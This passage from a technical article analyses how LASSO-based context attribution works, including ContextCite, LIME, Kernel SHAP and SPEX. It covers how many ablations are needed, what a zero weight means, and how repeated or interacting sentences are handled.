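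A smaller α finds weaker effects but lets in more noise. If we used an α of 0.13 with 32 ablations, the limit would fall to 0.54, and about a dozen irrelevant sentences would get non-zero weights.

ContextCite's α of 0.01 is far below the values in the table. With raw masks, undivided logits and 32 ablations, it would give nearly all irrelevant sentences zero weight only if σ were below about 0.04 log-odds. When the misfit is larger, LASSO fits part of it as signal and gives non-zero weights to sentences that have no effect, up to its maximum of 31 non-zero weights. Dividing the logit of a 50-token answer by 50 also divides the misfit by 50, so α = 0.01 is then large enough for a σ of up to about 1.9 in the original units.

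### Why 32 ablations can be enough for 98 sentences

For 98 sentences, OLS needs at least 99 ablations, but LASSO needs far fewer if only a few sentences are relevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that the number of ablations LASSO needs grows in proportion to k·log d, where k of the d sentences are relevant, because using an independent coin toss to keep or remove each sentence makes the regression problem well-behaved.

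We can see where k·log d comes from by assuming that there is no misfit at all. LASSO reduces each of the k relevant weights by about 4α, so the residuals still contain some of the signal from those sentences. This leftover signal has a standard deviation of 2α√k. Its chance covariance with the mask column of an irrelevant sentence therefore has a standard deviation of α√(k/n). The largest of the d − k such covariances must stay below α:

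$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\,\sqrt{2\ln(d-k)} < \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n > 2k\ln(d-k).$$

The penalty strength α cancels out. A larger α keeps the weights of irrelevant sentences at zero despite larger chance covariances, but it also shrinks the relevant weights more, which leaves more signal in the residuals.

The exact version is due to Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*. He studied the same LASSO objective with independent Gaussian columns, and counted a fit as successful if it gave non-zero weights to exactly the right variables, with the right signs. For large problems, the probability of success approaches one when

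$$n > 2k\ln(d-k) + k + 1$$

and the penalty is suitable. When n is clearly below this threshold, the probability approaches zero. In simulations with 128, 256 and 512 variables, the success rate rose steeply near the predicted number of observations, and more steeply in the larger problems.

Applied to documents of 98 and 872 sentences (the longest TyDi QA article), Wainwright's formula gives the following numbers of ablations.

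| Relevant sentences | 98 sentences | 872 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 22 | 31 |
| 3 | 32 | 45 |
| 5 | 52 | 74 |
| 10 | 101 | 147 |
| OLS, any number | 99 | 873 |

With two relevant sentences, an article almost nine times as long needs only nine more ablations. The number of relevant sentences matters much more than the length. In a 98-sentence article, 32 ablations are just enough if three sentences are relevant, but not if four are. With ten relevant sentences, LASSO needs slightly more ablations than OLS, although OLS would not set the other 88 weights to zero if there were any misfit.

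The result requires that the relevant columns not be nearly redundant and not predict any irrelevant column too well. Otherwise, LASSO may select the wrong column. Independent coin tosses meet both conditions on average. The penalty must also be large compared with σ√(ln(d − k)/n), to suppress the noise, but small compared with the weakest relevant effect. If that effect is too small, no penalty meets both requirements.

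Unlike Wainwright's setting, ContextCite's has columns of ones and zeros, and its noise is misfit that the masks determine. His thresholds also describe the limit of large problems, so the numbers in the table are only a rough guide for 98 sentences.

The leftover signal also raises the detection limits in the earlier table. With two relevant sentences and 32 ablations, the α needed rises from 0.27 to about 0.41, and the limit rises from 1.07 to about 1.6. LASSO would then set the weight of 1.25 in our example to zero. With 256 ablations, the limit rises only from 0.38 to 0.39.

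Other methods also try to keep the number of ablations low for long inputs. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) uses c·log K ablations, where c and K depend on the number of input features. It justifies the logarithm on the grounds that features in natural language depend on each other, and it chooses the settings by experiment. Liaw and colleagues' algorithm uses a number of model evaluations that depends on the desired accuracy, not on the length of the text. It does not require most effects to be exactly zero, but each evaluation also computes gradients and higher derivatives, so a user needs access to the model's internals. Liaw and colleagues tested it on a prompt with only 12 passages and note that removing each passage in turn may be faster at that size.

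### How sparse are real answers?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether real answers depend on only a few sentences. They had Llama-3-8B respond to 1,000 examples each from CNN DailyMail and Natural Questions, and treated each sentence of a response as a separate statement. For every statement, they removed each source in turn and applied their factor-of-two test of relevance. The number of relevant sources was often small, even in long documents.

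That supports a weaker kind of sparsity than Wainwright's formula assumes. Suppose 96 sentences each have a true weight of 0.2 or −0.2. Each changes the odds by only about 20%, so none would normally count as relevant. Together they add 96 × 0.2² × ¼ = 0.96 to the variance of the logits, almost as much as misfit with σ = 1. If LASSO sets all 96 weights to zero, their combined effect stays in the residuals as noise and makes larger effects harder to detect.

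In a second experiment on the same two datasets, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted LASSO and OLS surrogates to different numbers of ablations and compared their prediction errors on held-out masks. LASSO produced an accurate surrogate from just a few ablations. The researchers concluded that sparsity lets the surrogate learn more from each ablation.

OLS is a weak baseline. With 32 ablations, the OLS weights for an average Natural Questions article are not unique. An average CNN DailyMail article has about as many sentences as there are ablations, which is where OLS errors are largest. Any penalty that keeps the weights small would probably help here, including ridge regression, which produces no zeros. Since the experiment did not include ridge or a refit, it can't separate the effect of the zeros from the effect of shrinkage. It also measured prediction, and a surrogate can predict well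 while giving some sentences the wrong weights.

### Explanation as a message

Karakaya and Ercetin ask how many ablations any method would need to identify the relevant sources. They treat the list of relevant sources as a message that the analyst decodes from the model's responses. If any k of the d sources could be the relevant ones, the length of the message in bits is log₂ of the number of possible lists. There are 4,753 ways to choose two sentences out of 98, so that message contains 12.2 bits.

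If C is the most information that a single ablation can provide, the number of ablations T must satisfy

$$T > \frac{k}{C}\log_2\frac{d}{k}.$$

To estimate all d weights, when each lies between −B and B and we want a resolution of δ, the requirement is instead

$$T > \frac{d}{C}\log_2\frac{B}{\delta}.$$

Karakaya and Ercetin argue that this difference explains why LIME's sparse regression can succeed with fewer ablations than a dense regression. But the two formulas describe different tasks. The first covers only identifying the relevant sources, and it assumes there are k of them. If every sentence has some effect, the smaller number of ablations doesn't give the missing weights.

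LASSO can't change the signal-to-noise ratio of the responses, which limits how much information each ablation provides. With Gaussian noise, an ablation provides at most ½·log₂(1 + ratio) bits. For true weights of 2 and 1.25 and σ = 1, the maximum is 0.63 bits, so identifying the two sentences among 98 takes at least about 20 ablations, even if we know the sizes of the two weights in advance. Wainwright's formula for LASSO gives 22 ablations for two relevant sentences, not counting the extra ones needed because of noise.

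Karakaya and Ercetin also tested how close LASSO comes to the best possible method. Their simulation had 12 sources (d = 12), of which two had non-zero weights (k = 2). They drew those weights from a standard normal distribution and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With so few sources, it is possible to try all 66 pairs and choose the one that fits best. This exhaustive search began to succeed at about the number of ablations that their information estimate predicted. LASSO needed more ablations, and OLS needed the most.

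In the simulation, LASSO and OLS both rank the sources by the size of their weights and return the top k, with k known in advance. The experiment therefore tests which regression ranks the sources better, not whether LASSO's zeros identify the irrelevant ones. LASSO could rank the right two sources highest but also give non-zero weights to five others, and this would still count as a success in the simulation, even though a real user, who doesn't know k, wouldn't know to keep only the top two.

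### Noise and misfit tested separately

In another pair of simulations, Karakaya and Ercetin used fewer ablations than sources and gave each relevant source a weight of 1 or −1. They fitted LASSO and ridge regression, again selected the sources with the k largest weights, and recorded how often each method failed to select exactly the relevant sources.

One simulation had random noise but no misfit. As the noise decreased, the failure rates of LASSO and ridge both fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0, but LASSO's became low at a higher noise level than ridge's. We would expect this from the sampling-error calculations when the truth is sparse.

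In the other simulation, Karakaya and Ercetin replaced random noise with interactions between pairs of sources, so the effect of one source depended on which others were present. When the interactions were weak, LASSO still did better than ridge. As they grew, both methods reached an error floor, a failure rate that stayed above zero even at moderate or high ratios of linear signal to interaction. Treating the misfit from interactions as ordinary noise would miss this floor.

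Part of the floor may come from how the simulation defines the right answer. Suppose a source has a linear weight of zero but interacts with several others. With random masks, those others are present about half the time, so the source can still change the response on average. A linear surrogate would then give it a non-zero weight, but the simulation counts it as irrelevant. More ablations would reduce the sampling error but would not remove this disagreement.

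### Smaller sources need more ablations

Splitting the input into smaller pieces makes an explanation more precise if the fit can still find the right pieces. Karakaya and Ercetin tested this on a photograph of an astronaut, which they divided into different numbers of regions. In place of a model, they used a simple program that summed the brightness of the face area and added some random noise. With 300 ablations, the recovered map matched the face well when there were well under 150 regions. The match worsened as the number of regions approached 300 and then largely disappeared.

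It is unclear how far that result applies to LASSO, because the description of the experiment gives ridge regression as the fitting method but the caption to the results gives LASSO. A dense method like ridge regression should fail when the number of regions approaches the number of ablations, but a sparse method like LASSO might not. Karakaya and Ercetin report a second experiment on the same image with LASSO. The match also fell sharply in that experiment once the list of relevant regions contained more information than the ablations could supply.

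The theory holds k, the number of relevant pieces, fixed as d, the total number of pieces, grows. Under that assumption, dividing the input more finely adds few ablations. By Wainwright's formula, finding two relevant words among 2,000 takes 34 ablations, compared with 22 for two relevant sentences among 98. But dividing a face into smaller regions increases the number of regions that belong to it, and dividing a relevant sentence into words may produce several relevant words. If ten of the 2,000 words are relevant, the formula gives 163 ablations.

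Karakaya and Ercetin suggest that explanations of individual tokens face the same limit, but they leave testing this to future work. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had already applied ContextCite to single words on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with questions that involve counting and arithmetic. ContextCite matched or outperformed the other methods they tested, but its linear datamodeling scores were lower for words than for sentences. They suggest this could be because a statement depends on many words, which would raise k, or because words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do, which would raise σ. More ablations would help with a larger k, but a linear surrogate still could not represent the dependence between words.

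## What does a zero mean in LIME and in SHAP?

ContextCite uses a fixed penalty, so the number of sentences with non-zero weights varies from one answer to the next. In LIME, the user sets the maximum number of features in advance, and any feature that isn't selected gets zero. SHAP is built on Shapley values, which are zero for any feature that never changes the output. But the standard SHAP software also selects features, so a feature can get zero because it wasn't selected.

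### A fixed number of words

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define a LIME explanation as the surrogate that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here f is the probability that a classifier assigns to a class, g is the surrogate, and Ω(g) measures the surrogate's complexity. The first term is a squared error in which ablations close to the original input x count for more:

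$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/h^2\big).$$

z′ is a mask, z is the text that remains, D is a distance and h sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. In text explanations the sources are usually distinct words, so removing a word removes all of its occurrences.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance. If we measure it between masks, a mask that keeps a share p of the words is at distance 1 − √p from the mask that keeps them all. With h = 0.25, a mask that keeps 81% of the words gets a weight of 0.85, one that keeps 49% gets 0.24, and one that keeps 25% gets 0.02. A LIME explanation with this setting therefore mostly describes what happens when only a few words are missing, unlike a ContextCite explanation.

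LIME also draws its masks differently. It first picks how many words to keep, with every number equally likely, then picks which ones. Because this number varies widely, a mask that keeps one word is more likely to keep another. Before the distance weighting, any two mask columns have a correlation of about ⅓, so the soft-thresholding formula for uncorrelated columns no longer holds exactly.

Ribeiro and colleagues use a hard limit for the complexity term Ω, which is zero if the surrogate has at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K words exactly would mean comparing every possible set, and there are about 2 × 10^16 ways to choose 10 words out of 200. They approximate this with K-LASSO, which follows the LASSO path, lowering the penalty from a large value until K words have non-zero weights. It then discards the LASSO weights and refits those K words by least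 squares.

In the six-sentence document, K-LASSO with K = 2 picks sentences A and B, which enter the path first. Sentence C gets zero because it enters third. It would still get zero if its weight were 1.10 instead of 0.15, and with K = 3 it would get its full weight. The zero means only that the sentence was not among the K chosen.

K has more to do with the reader than with the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that nobody can make sense of hundreds or thousands of contributing features, and suggest that K could be as large as the user can handle, though they kept it constant in their own experiments. If a single word decides a prediction and K is 10, the procedure will normally still select nine other words. These tend to be the words that happened to correlate most with the output, and the refit removes the shrinkage that would have kept their weights small.

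"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, explains a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the explanation included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Even in a short list, three such words are enough to show that something is wrong with the classifier. But a list without them would not have shown that the classifier was sound, because a meaningless word ranked eleventh gets zero when K, the maximum number of words in the explanation, is 10.

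### LIME without LASSO

The 2016 LIME paper uses LASSO, but the Python package of the same name does so only if the user chooses the "lasso_path" option. According to LIME's documentation, the default method of feature selection is "auto". For explanations of up to six features, "auto" uses forward selection, which adds features to the surrogate one at a time. For longer explanations, it fits a surrogate to all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. Text explanations have ten features by default, so a user who changes no settings gets the ten features with the largest weights. The package then fits the surrogate again on the selected features, by default with ridge regression.

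The R version has the same "auto" rule, and R-universe's *Package 'lime'* specifies ridge regression for both of its selection methods. All the zeros in a default explanation from either package therefore come from cutting the list of features to a set length.

This works because LIME usually explains models that take little compute to run. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 ablations. The Python package also runs 5,000 ablations per text by default, far more than most texts have distinct words, so a dense regression can estimate every weight before the package discards most of them. ContextCite often has fewer ablations than sentences, so it can't start with a dense regression.

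For images, the Python package keeps up to 100,000 features by default. An image is normally divided into far fewer regions, so the surrogate keeps them all and gives almost none of them zero weight. A separate display function highlights only five regions by default, so a region that looks irrelevant in the picture may still have a non-zero weight.

Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, does use LASSO for its version of LIME. In its source code, the default surrogate is scikit-learn's LASSO with α = 0.01, fitted once with no limit K on the number of features. A fair coin toss decides each entry of a mask. The distance weighting is weak because the default width is 1.0. If the features have similar magnitudes, an ablation that keeps 49% of them has 96% of the weight of the complete input.

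These defaults are close to ContextCite's procedure, and a zero means nearly the same thing in both. However, Captum fits whatever number the model returns, so the threshold may be in percentage points instead of log-odds.

Captum's default number of ablations is 25, although its documentation text gives 50. It also treats every number in the input as a separate feature by default, although the documentation recommends grouping them. Without grouping, a 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 features. With 25 ablations, LASSO's limit on non-zero weights would leave at least 760 of them at zero, however the model uses them.

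### When is a Shapley value zero?

Suppose we start with an empty article and add its sentences one at a time in random order, noting how much the logit changes as each one arrives. A sentence's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed this average in the early 1950s as a way of dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. If g(S) is the logit when the model sees only the sentences in the set S, and N is the set of all d sentences, the value of sentence i is

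$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[g(S \cup \{i\}) - g(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sentences in S come before sentence i.

In every order, the changes add up to the whole difference between the empty and the complete article. Their averages must do the same:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = g(N) - g(\varnothing).$$

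*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) calls this sum rule local accuracy, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls it completeness. LASSO's shrinkage usually breaks the rule, even when effects are additive.

If adding a sentence never changes the logit, whichever other sentences are present, every bracket in the formula is zero, and so is the sentence's Shapley value. Game theorists call this the dummy rule. Lundberg and Lee's missingness rule sounds similar, but it assigns zero to features that are absent from the original input, such as a word that doesn't occur in the document. When the sources are the document's own sentences, all of them are present in the original input, so missingness never applies.

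Lundberg and Lee add a third rule, consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score must not fall. They show that the Shapley values are the only linear explanation that satisfies all three rules. LIME's choice of distance weighting and penalty doesn't recover these values, so LIME must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

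The dummy rule doesn't work in reverse, because a sentence can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect the answer. Suppose the first sentence of a two-sentence document raises the logit from 0 to 1 alone, the second raises it from 0 to 3 alone, and both together give 2. The first sentence raises the logit by 1 when added first and lowers it by 1 when added second, so its Shapley value is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. Yet removing it from the complete document would raise the logit from 2 to 3. The second sentence gets the entire total of 2.

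Whether a feature gets exactly zero also depends on what it means to remove a feature. For example, a model might use only a person's height in centimetres, while the data also list the height in inches. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a partial input as the model's expected output given the known features. Under that definition, either column provides the same information, so the two share the credit equally, even though the model doesn't use the inches. The inches get zero only if removing a feature means replacing its value with values from other people, independently of the remaining columns. Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based explanation.

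Lundberg's `shap` package takes the second approach. According to its documentation, the Kernel SHAP explainer replaces a missing feature with the values that feature takes in a background dataset. If the feature's value in the input is the same as in every row of that dataset, replacing it changes nothing, so its Shapley value is zero no matter how much the model relies on it for other inputs. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* states more generally that Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs for masked versions of the input.

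Removing a sentence usually means deleting it, so an exact zero describes how the model responds to the shortened documents. Such zeros must be rare, though, because almost every deletion has some effect. Computing exact Shapley values for a 98-sentence article would require up to 2^98 ablations.

### Kernel SHAP turns the average into a regression

Lundberg and Lee found a way to get Shapley values from the same kind of weighted regression that LIME uses. Their method, Kernel SHAP, has no penalty at all, so Ω = 0. A mask that keeps s of the d sources has the weight

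$$\pi(s) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d - s)}.$$

If the regression covers every possible mask, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Here is how the weights compare with LIME's and ContextCite's for the six-sentence document:

| Sentences kept | Kernel SHAP | LIME, h = 0.25 | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | infinite | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.58 | 1 |
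| 3 | 0.028 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.004 | 1 |
| 0 | infinite | undefined | 1 |

Only the proportions within a column matter. LIME's weight falls as more sentences are removed, while Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to masks that keep very few or nearly all of the sentences. In a 98-sentence article, masks that keep exactly one sentence or all but one carry about a fifth of the total finite weight, although fair coin tosses would almost never produce such a mask.

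The two infinite weights force the surrogate to match the model exactly on the empty and the complete input, which imposes the sum rule. Software can impose the same conditions by fixing the intercept and solving for one coefficient in terms of the others.

In practice the regression uses only a sample of the masks, and Sarpong and Commey say its weights match the exact Shapley values in expectation. A source with a true value of zero will therefore usually get a small non-zero weight. Captum's version of Kernel SHAP, for example, fits an ordinary linear regression to sampled masks, with no penalty or selection. It replaces the infinite weights with 1,000,000 and gives all other masks a weight of 1, because it already samples them in proportion to the Shapley kernel.

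### Kernel SHAP with selection

The published Kernel SHAP method has no penalty, but the `shap` package can still give features a value of zero. By default, its `l1_reg` option drops features before the package estimates the values.

Setting the option to "num_features(10)" keeps the top ten features, and the user can choose another number. "aic" and "bic" use the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which weigh the quality of the fit against the number of non-zero weights. A plain number sets α in scikit-learn's LASSO. Geada's *Compare the three regularization choices in original repo* lists the routines behind these settings as LARS path, LassoLarsIC and Lasso, all of which can compute LASSO fits.

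Older versions defaulted to "auto", which applied AIC selection when the explainer had run less than 20% of the possible masks, and no selection otherwise. The default number of ablations is 2,048 plus twice the number of features. With 13 features, that is 2,074 of 8,192 possible masks, or 25%, so the package kept every feature. With 14 features, it is 2,076 of 16,384, or 13%, so the package applied selection. Any document of ordinary length has far more features than that, so users who kept the default settings were already getting selected features.

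According to SHAP's documentation, the default changed to "num_features(10)" in version 0.47.0. The developers had earlier planned the change for version 0.29, according to a warning preserved in a notebook by Contextual AI. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date version 0.47.0 to 5 March 2025 but don't list the new default among its changes.

A user who upgraded could therefore get different zeros from the same code and model. With 12 features, the old default kept them all and the new one drops two. With 98 sentences, the old default used AIC to choose how many to keep, and the new one gives at least 88 of them zero weight. Other software may still follow the earlier rule. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, which documents an explainer built on the `shap` package, lists "auto" as the default and says that setting the option to 0 or False turns selection off.

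### Where the dropped values go

SHAP's documentation describes the estimation as a "debiased lasso", which means LASSO only selects the features, and a second fit, without the penalty, estimates their values. According to the documentation, the values for each explained input also add up to the model's output minus its expected output. Since the dropped features contribute nothing to this sum, the second fit must make the remaining features account for all of it.

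Suppose the six OLS weights of the running example were exact Shapley values. They add up to 3.40, and the selection keeps only A and B, whose values of 2.10 and 1.20 add up to 3.30. The four dropped sentences have a combined value of 0.15 − 0.08 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.10, so the sum rule requires the values of A and B to rise by a total of 0.10.

To see how they share it, write δ_i for the change in sentence i's value. The Shapley kernel treats all sentences alike. If the fit covers every mask and the changes sum to zero, the weighted squared error grows in proportion to

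$$\sum_i \delta_i^2.$$

The dropped sentences' values go to zero, so their changes are fixed. The changes for A and B must add up to 0.10, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each is 0.05. The refit therefore gives 2.15 for A and 1.25 for B.

The next table compares this with the other procedures. The K-LASSO column assumes the balanced, equally weighted masks of the original example.

| Sentence | Shapley value | Kernel SHAP, two kept | K-LASSO, K = 2 | LASSO, α = 0.05 |
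|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| B | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | −0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.30 | 2.90 |

All three procedures give the same four sentences zero weight, but they treat the effects of those sentences differently. K-LASSO doesn't require the weights to add up to a fixed total, so the intercept can adjust and the weights of A and B stay the same. LASSO shrinks both weights, and Kernel SHAP raises them.

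The increase is harmless here because the dropped values are few and partly cancel out, but a long document may have many that don't. Suppose 88 of an article's 98 sentences each have a Shapley value of 0.05, and the default setting drops all of them. Their combined value is 4.40, so each of the ten remaining sentences gains 0.44. A sentence with a true value of 0.10 would get a value of 0.54, raising its apparent effect on the odds from 11% to 72%. A sentence with a true value of −0.20 would get +0.24, as if it supported the answer.

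Since the displayed values still add up to the right total, checking the sum won't reveal the problem. Running the explainer again with more features, or with selection turned off, would show whether the largest values depend on which features the first run left out.

The next table shows what a zero means in each method and what could change it while the model stays the same.

| Method | What a zero means | What else could change it |
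|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | The source never changes the output, or its positive and negative effects cancel on average | The definition of removal, including any background data |
| Kernel SHAP with selection | The selection step dropped the source, and the remaining sources absorbed its value | The `l1_reg` setting, the package version, the sampled masks |
| LIME | The source was not among the K chosen | K, the selection method, the distance weighting, the sampled masks |
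| ContextCite | The covariance between the source's mask column and the residuals was no larger than α | α, the units of the output, the number of ablations, the sampled masks |

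## When does LASSO zero out a sentence that mattered?

LASSO misses some real effects because they are smaller than its detection limit, but it can also give zero weight to a sentence with a large effect. A surrogate weight averages a sentence's effect over masks that remove about half of the document. If a sentence matters only when certain other sentences are present, that average can be tiny even though the sentence helps determine the answer.

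### Facts that appear more than once

Suppose m sentences in an article state the same fact. The model needs to see it only once, and seeing it raises the log-odds of the answer by c. In an ablation, a copy makes a difference only if the mask removes the other m − 1 copies, which happens with probability 1/2^(m−1). The average effect of each copy is therefore

$$w_i = \frac{c}{2^{m-1}}.$$

For c = 5, this gives the following weights before any penalty, next to the scores from two other methods. The last column is the chance that none of 32 random masks removes every copy.

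| Copies | Surrogate weight of each | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | No mask removes them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | almost 0% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0 | 1.25 | 13% |
| 6 | 0.156 | 0 | 0.83 | 60% |
| 8 | 0.039 | 0 | 0.625 | 88% |

If eight sentences state the same fact, LASSO with a threshold of 0.04 gives them all zero weight, even though the answer depends on that fact. When σ = 1, 32 ablations need a stronger penalty, which zeroes out every copy when there are only four. Leave-one-out scores fail with two copies, because removing one leaves the other in place. The copies' Shapley values always add up to 5, the fact's whole effect, because in a random order exactly one copy comes first and gets all of it.

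A smaller α wouldn't reliably give the eight copies nonzero weight. In 88% of explanations, at least one copy remains in each of the 32 runs, so the logits don't show the effect of removing the fact and no regression could find it. In most of the others, a single mask removes all eight copies, and its logit is 5 lower than we would otherwise expect. But that mask also removes about half of the article's other sentences, and LASSO may attribute the drop to some of them. Even with 256 ablations, there is a 37% chance that no mask removes all eight copies.

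Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear surrogate to fail when information is repeated. Their check on held-out ablations detects this failure when a fact appears two or three times. With eight copies, the check can miss it, because the held-out masks, like those used for the fit, hardly ever remove every copy. A better check is to add one ablation that removes the entire article. The surrogate would predict a logit about 5 too high, which would show that its weights are missing something.

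### How common are repeated facts?

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for repeated facts in long documents that mix text, tables and charts. They took questions from existing benchmarks whose evidence annotators had already located, and searched for other places that established the same fact. In the main test sample, 19.5% of 154 questions had at least one such copy. Copies were common in financial reports (14 of 26 questions, including an earlier sample) and rare in tutorial slides (4%). A language model labelled the copies. Two human reviewers rechecked 15 questions it had labelled copy-free and found copies in 2 of them, so the true rate may be closer to 30%.

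The researchers then masked the evidence for questions that a model had answered correctly. For facts with copies, the models kept between 76% and 94% of their correct answers, depending on the model, when only the marked location was hidden, and between 20% and 53% when every known copy was hidden. For facts without copies, they kept only 11% to 33% when the marked location was hidden. Each model had only 25 to 32 questions with copies, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is large for all four models.

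These results are a serious problem for leave-one-out scores but a smaller one for a LASSO surrogate, because two copies of a fact each keep half of its effect. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B summarises a news article about a gambling firm. The article's opening sentence reports a director's arrest over a £21m fraud, and a later line repeats most of it. The two sentences get weights of 19.1 and 10.8, far above any plausible threshold. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that an ablation-based method splits the credit among copies. A LASSO surrogate would drop every copy of a fact only if there were many copies or the fact's effect was weak to begin with.

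The best remedy is to treat all copies as one source. A single coin toss then keeps or removes the whole group, and the group's weight is the full 5. This requires finding the copies first, but software can do much of that. When Yuan and colleagues masked copies that a program had found, they closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking every annotated one. The group's weight doesn't show which copy the model used. As they point out, no pattern of masking could show this if each copy alone is sufficient.

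How much credit a copy deserves depends partly on what the reader wants to know. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes RISE, which credits a passage only with what the rest of the context can't supply. Copies then score low by design, which suits a reader who wants to know what can safely be cut. The same paper warns that duplicates can inflate the credit given by perturbation methods, since each copy is another thing to remove. Random half-masks can't inflate the total when any one copy suffices, because each of the m copies gets a weight of c/2^(m−1), and these weights never add up to more than c, the effect of having at least one copy.

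*MaxShapley* (2025) uses a language model to rate how well each source supports each key point of an answer. For each point, the value of a set of sources is the highest rating among them. If two sources have ratings of 1 and 0.8 for the same point, their Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.4. Neither source gets zero, but the scores come from ratings of support, so they don't show what caused the answer.

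### Sentences that work together

Two sentences can also matter together. Suppose an answer needs both an album's singer and its release date, which are in different sentences. Keeping only one of the sentences does nothing, and keeping both raises the log-odds by 5. Each sentence then has an average effect of 2.5, because the other is present half the time.

The worst case for a linear surrogate is a pair of sentences whose effects cancel. Suppose a question is about a lamp that starts on. In one sentence of the text, Ann presses the switch, and in another, Ben does. The model correctly answers that the lamp is on. If we delete only one of these sentences, the lamp should be off, but if we delete both, it should be on again. Averaged over all masks, Ann's sentence raises the logit for "on" as often as it lowers it, so its weight is zero, and so is the weight of Ben's.

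The table shows the logit for each pattern, relative to its lowest value. The interaction is the coefficient w₁₂ that the surrogate would need if we added a term w₁₂v₁v₂ for the pair.

| Pattern | Neither kept | One kept | Both kept | Surrogate weight of each | Leave-one-out | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | −5 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
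| The effects cancel | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

A surrogate gives the same two weights whether the sentences repeat each other or depend on each other. Leave-one-out scores distinguish these cases and also find the cancelling pair. Shapley values don't help, because for two sentences they equal the surrogate weights in every row.

When an answer needs k sentences at once, each gets a weight of c/2^(k−1), so weights shrink in long chains of reasoning as they do for repeated facts. In practice, the joint effect c may be large enough to keep these weights above zero. In a Hotpot QA example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the question asks for an artist who worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The sentence naming Steven Wilson's album has a weight of 1.82, the one with its release date 1.79, and the one linking him to King Crimson 1.46.

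In the lamp example, OLS would also give both sentences zero weight with unlimited ablations, because the effects cancel in the average that any linear surrogate estimates. The LASSO penalty is therefore not the cause. When an effect is diluted, the linear surrogate gives the sentence a small weight, and the penalty then sets that weight to zero.

### Surrogates with interactions

LASSO can select combinations of sentences as easily as single sentences if the surrogate model includes terms for them, and some existing methods use it this way. But listing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 98 sentences form 4,753 pairs and 152,096 triples.

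*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) finds the combinations of sources that matter without listing every possible combination. It chooses the masks using a pattern borrowed from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. A decoding algorithm then recovers the important combinations from the model's outputs. This works with around 1,000 sources if only a few combinations have large effects. On three datasets, SPEX predicted the outputs for random masks up to about 20% better than methods that score each source separately.

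One SPEX example is a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". When scored separately, "never" and "fails" look like two positive words, but SPEX identifies them as a double negative. Another example is a Hotpot QA question with 128 sentences of context, where the most important three-way interaction consists of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) observes that these annotations are flat sets. They confirm that SPEX picked relevant text, but not that the model combined it in the way the interaction implies.

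Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on an altered version of the trolley problem, where the trolley is moving away from the five people on the track. When asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP assigned the most harmful influence to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle rather than the altered one. A list of separate weights could include all four words without showing that they interact.

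For 100 sources and combinations of up to five, SPEX needs about 20,000 ablations, each a run of the model, compared with ContextCite's 32. *ProxySPEX* reduces this roughly tenfold, which is still some 2,000 runs for a single answer. It fits gradient boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, and then extracts the interactions from the trees. Its predictions were about 15% to 25% better than those from separate scores, and around 200 terms were enough to describe a response.

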